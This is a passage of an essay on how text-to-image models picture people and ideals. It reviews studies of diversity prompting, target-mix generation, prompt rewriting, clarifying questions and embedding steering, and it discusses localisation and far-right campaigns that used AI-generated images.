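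In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI says users can change its defaults through personalisation settings and explicit prompts. It also states an "eventual goal" of making images from underspecified prompts "more localized to any one user's particular location". The addendum doesn't explain how the service would determine that location or whether users could change it. The April 2026 card doesn't mention the goal, so it's unclear from the card whether OpenAI still has it.

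### Asking for variety

A user who dislikes a model's defaults can simply ask for diversity. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested this with five models and five jobs. They generated ten images of each job from a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a prompt with explicit instructions to be diverse. These are the results for chief executives:

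| Model | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Imagen 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 100% | 60% | 56% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Grok-2 Image | 90% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

With ten images, the margin of error can reach about 31 percentage points, so chance may explain the smaller changes but not the largest ones. Grok-2 went from showing no women to showing only women, which is no more diverse. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo similarly replaced all-white nurses with all-Black ones and all-white teachers with all-Asian ones.

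One likely reason is that each run is independent, so a model that responds to "diverse" by drawing a less typical person may draw the same kind of person every time.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, avoid this problem by planning the whole set. The user declares a target, such as equal shares, the mix in American employment statistics, or a mix of their own. A language model looks up any statistics it needs and writes a prompt for each group. The software then gives each group its share of the images:

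N_i ≈ q_i × N

Here N is the total number of images and q_i is the target share for group i. With 50 images and equal shares for five groups, each group's prompt produces ten.

Nizam and Davis tested the method on four older models. In the main one, a version of Stable Diffusion, 69% of the ordinary pictures of high-status jobs, such as judge and surgeon, showed people with the second-lightest of six skin types. With a target of equal shares, that share fell to 27%, while the combined share of the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. The researchers measured the remaining gap from an even split between light, medium and dark skin by adding up the squared differences between the actual and target shares. This error fell by an average of 69% to 91%, depending on the model.

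The software also saves the target, its sources and the language model's confidence in them, a record that ordinary defaults lack. A critic who can see it can object to the target itself, or accept the target and check whether the pictures match it.

For ideals, though, the method has little data to use. When the prompt is "a happy person", the language model is supposed to report zero confidence and return no statistics. The system then uses equal shares of the six skin types unless the user sets something else. A user who expects the software to find the right mix therefore gets the researchers' choice.

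The target also covers only who appears, and Nizam and Davis didn't check whether adding a group's name to the prompt changed the clothes or setting.

### Do users like the corrected pictures?

A service can also rewrite prompts to remove stereotypes without asking the user to do anything. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested this with 100 prompts that named a nationality, a job or a quality such as "beautiful". Three commercial image services made four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, checked the pictures against a list of possible stereotypes, such as clothing, age and background. The score is the share of listed items for which it found a stereotype.

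GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts. It turned "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" into a request for a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. The average score fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for jobs and from 0.37 to 0.18 for qualities. Using one model to write the prompts and score the results could make the method look better than it is. But two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with about 88% of them.

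The rewriting changed backgrounds and clothes more reliably than it changed the people. The musicians were still Black men with guitars, now at a concert, and the dietitians were still all women.

The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States and asked each to compare nine pairs of original and corrected sets. Although the corrected sets had much lower stereotype scores, participants preferred them only slightly more often: they chose the corrected set 72 times and the original 66 times, and had no clear preference in the other 15 cases.

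Some participants chose the pictures that matched what they already had in mind. Others may have had a better reason to prefer the originals, since the corrected pictures often lost local detail. A picture of an office in a generic city doesn't help someone who wants a Bangladeshi market, even if it scores lower for stereotypes.

One participant first saw a set of images of "a beautiful person" that showed mostly light-skinned women, and said it fitted their idea of beauty. After seeing a more varied set, they preferred that one. This is a single interview, but it illustrates a problem for any system that relies on stated preferences. If the service had asked this person beforehand, they would probably have requested the first set.

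### A question before the picture

A service could also ask what the user wants before it draws anything. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that lists the ambiguous parts of a prompt, explains why each is ambiguous and writes questions about them. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so the system needs to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it can be expected to bring. In simplified form,

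V(a) = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | a, o)] − max_y E(U(y))

where a is the question, o is the answer, y is the description sent to the image model, and U(y) measures how well it suits the user. Suppose half of all users who type "a happy family" want a city flat and half want a farmhouse, and a picture is worth 1 if it shows the right home and 0 if it doesn't. Without asking, the best guess is worth 0.5 on average. After asking, the picture is worth 1, so the question has a value of 0.5.

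To train an assistant on this principle, the team took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. A second language model played a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% with or without training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

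The team then ran 456 sessions with 76 people. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and chose how many questions to answer, up to 15. Their pictures matched the photographs better with the trained assistant than with the untrained version, and they spent less time and answered fewer questions.

This is good evidence that questions help people get a picture they already have in mind. But someone who wants "a better society" may not have a picture in mind, and a question such as "Should the buildings have solar panels?" could give them an idea rather than bring out one they already had. Participants also never directly saw the full description that the assistant sent to the image model, so they couldn't check what the assistant had filled in without asking them.

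Another difficulty is that the formula builds a default into the choice of questions. If the assistant estimates that 95% of users want a family with two parents, a question about parents has a value of only 0.05. The assistant will probably ask about something else, and the other 5% of users will get two parents without being asked.

Even good questions may not be enough. At Utrecht University, Chambers asked students making pictures of utopias how three different people would experience their world, and for whom it would be a dystopia. Most of the pictures still showed only a superficial view of a technological future.

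### What twenty added scenes can show

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, whose audit found the man at the office desk, also tested whether steering could broaden a model's pictures of human values. They chose 20 values that the three open models in their audit had depicted narrowly. For each value and model, they identified which settings, company and activities were rare or missing, and a language model wrote 20 scenes to fill the gaps. One scene for "a successful person" described a group of different ages celebrating at home.

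They added the scenes in two ways. The simpler one attached the scene to the prompt as text. The other left the prompt alone and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside the model:

ĉ = c_base + λ M ⊙ (c_aux − c_∅)

Here c_base, c_aux and c_∅ represent the original prompt, the added scene and an empty prompt, and λ sets the strength of the change. M restricts the change to the unused positions after the prompt. The program applied the change only early in each run, then returned to the original prompt for the details.

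Breadth rose sharply:

| Model | Original | Scene added as text | Scene added inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.48 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 | 17.3 | 22.2 |

The attractiveness score hardly changed for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, but fell from 5.41 to just over 4 for Stable Diffusion. Looking through FLUX.2's pictures, the researchers also saw a difference that breadth doesn't measure. Pictures with the scene added as text kept the formal or elite settings it was meant to replace more often than pictures made with the other method.

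The design of the test explains most of the rise in breadth. Each steered set of 50 images contained two from each of the 20 added scenes and ten from the original prompt. Suppose each added scene forms its own prototype, and the ten original images keep FLUX.2's breadth of 3.3. The expected breadth is then

1 / [20 × (2/50)² + (10/50)² / 3.3] ≈ 23

FLUX.2's results of 18.7 and 21.5 are slightly below this figure. They show that the model could draw most of the added scenes as distinct pictures. This was worth testing because some defaults might have been too strong to override. But the results don't show that the model's defaults changed. A user who types "a successful person" without an added scene will still get the man at the desk.

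A service could add such scenes automatically, so users would see more variety without any effort. But the language model that wrote the scenes would also select them, which would be closer to a developer's planned set than to a user's decision.

### The case for leaving it to users

Users know things about their own needs that no developer can know. A farming cooperative that wants a poster of a better future needs fields and tractors, while a children's hospital needs something else, and neither should have to accept a company's idea of progress. Steering can also serve people whose ideals are too rare for a default set, since someone whose vision is shared by only one person in a thousand can still describe it, even though it would never be included in a set of eight.

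This argument is strongest when the picture concerns the user's own life. If someone's idea of happiness is living alone with three cats, nobody else has much standing to object. A developer whose model kept adding a spouse and children would be overriding the user's decision.

Steering also makes a poor default less harmful, but only when users notice the problem and fix it. In the interviews by Barve and colleagues, people asked to describe what they expected to see talked about backgrounds, clothes and expressions, and seldom mentioned sex or ethnicity unless it was already prominent in the picture. Users who don't think about who is in the picture won't specify that in their prompts.

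People also tend to leave default settings alone, in pension plans as well as in software. OpenAI's addendum doesn't give figures for how many people use the personalisation settings. If only a small minority do, the settings are little evidence that everyone else has chosen what they see, and a developer can't fairly use them to excuse a lopsided default.

Stored preferences save users some work, but they don't always help. In Kieran Snyder's collection of pictures, ChatGPT was supposed to use the information it had about people, but it still drew many of them as a different race or sex. Preferences can also go out of date. A setting someone chose at 20 may still shape their pictures of a good life at 30, after they have forgotten it.

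### When the picture fits the place

Fitting images to the user's location would solve a real problem. A user in Nairobi who asks for a picture of a happy family at breakfast shouldn't have to type "in Kenya" to avoid an American kitchen.

A user's location doesn't reveal what they want. They could be a recent immigrant, a member of a minority or a tourist. A service that relies on location might also produce a stereotype of the place. A Finn who never mentioned Finland could get snow and pines, and would have no obvious way to find out why.

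Location is an even worse guide for people who want their society to change. When a user asked for pictures of Iranian schoolgirls in 2040, the pictures kept the hijab that protesters were contesting. With automatic localisation, a girl in Tehran who objects to the hijab might ask for "a better school" and get the same picture without mentioning Iran, because the service would treat local customs as evidence of what she wants.

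A less intrusive design would show the assumption and let the user change it, for example with a note under the picture that reads "Set in Iran, based on your location". The girl could then remove the location, or keep it and ask for different clothes. The note would make the choice to localise visible, though she would still have to think of the alternative herself.

### Ideals that never meet

Unlike a happy home, a better society has to be shared. Suppose two neighbours each ask for a picture of a better version of their street. The one who drives gets wider parking spaces, and the one with small children gets trees and a playground where the cars used to be. Both get what they asked for, but neither sees what the other wants or what they would lose if the other got it.

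Personalised pictures could let people become attached to incompatible plans before they find out they disagree. A town meeting where everyone looks at the same drawings is more awkward, but it makes the disagreement visible. But people have always imagined different futures, and a picture can make a private idea easier to explain to someone else. Nobody appears to have tested whether personalised pictures push people's ideals further apart.

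A service could draw what the user asked for and offer one or two different visions of the future beside it. This would help people who can't request an alternative because they have never thought of one. Some users would find the extra pictures preachy, particularly if they had given detailed instructions, so the approach makes more sense for a short prompt such as "a better society" than for a long one.

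### An ideal society without some group

Some users will want pictures of a society without certain groups of people. EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes pictures from an election campaign by the German party AfD. Some showed an "ideal Germany" of blond, blue-eyed people, while others showed dark-skinned migrants supposedly profiting from the state.

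Two Dutch members of parliament secretly ran a Facebook page full of AI-generated anti-immigrant material, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant. DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025) names them as Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns of the far-right PVV. One picture showed Frans Timmermans, the leader of a rival party, in handcuffs, and the responses included at least ten death threats. The page disappeared shortly after de Volkskrant contacted the two men. The PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, who had shared material from the page, apologised to Timmermans.

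The page received 74 million views between June and October 2025, according to EUobserver. In a parliamentary debate in December 2024, Boon denied any involvement. Parliament's integrity board investigated him after sixteen complaints and reported that he never answered its questions (College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer, 2026).

These pictures mostly attacked people rather than depicting an ideal, so the German ones are closer to a user's request for "a perfect Netherlands without Muslims". Respect for users gives them a strong claim to decide how to picture their own lives, but a much weaker claim to a picture in which the country is perfect because their neighbours are gone, since the neighbours have a stake in that picture too.

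A service could still have reasons to draw it. A novelist might need the scene for a book about a racist regime, and a teacher might want to show how propaganda works. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI aims to block extremist propaganda and recruitment material, but allows hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context.

The law does not settle the matter either, because a company can decline to draw something that its users may legally publish. In August 2025, Wilders posted a picture that paired a young blonde woman, labelled with his own party's name, with an angry-looking older woman in a headscarf, labelled with a rival party's name. Prosecutors considered whether it was a criminal insult to a group or incitement to hatred, and later dismissed the complaints (NL Times, *Prosecutors drop case against Wilders over controversial election campaign post*, 2026).

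A service could also apply the rule for default sets to requests, and refuse to present a group's exclusion as part of the ideal unless the context shows a critical or educational purpose. This would stop users who state their aim, but others could easily avoid the rule by asking for "a sunny street with blond families" and adding a message about migrants in a caption later. Refusing every such prompt would also block innocent pictures of Swedish villages.

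Tools for setting a target mix have the same weakness. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, and 86% of the resulting pictures fell into the darkest skin type. A user could just as easily set a target of 100% white people. Nizam and Davis warn that people could misuse the method to enforce exclusionary preferences, and they don't claim that it prevents biased targets.

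If the saved target stayed with the picture after publication, it would at least show that someone had asked for an all-white society. People who saw the Dutch Facebook page had no such record and didn't know that members of parliament were running it.
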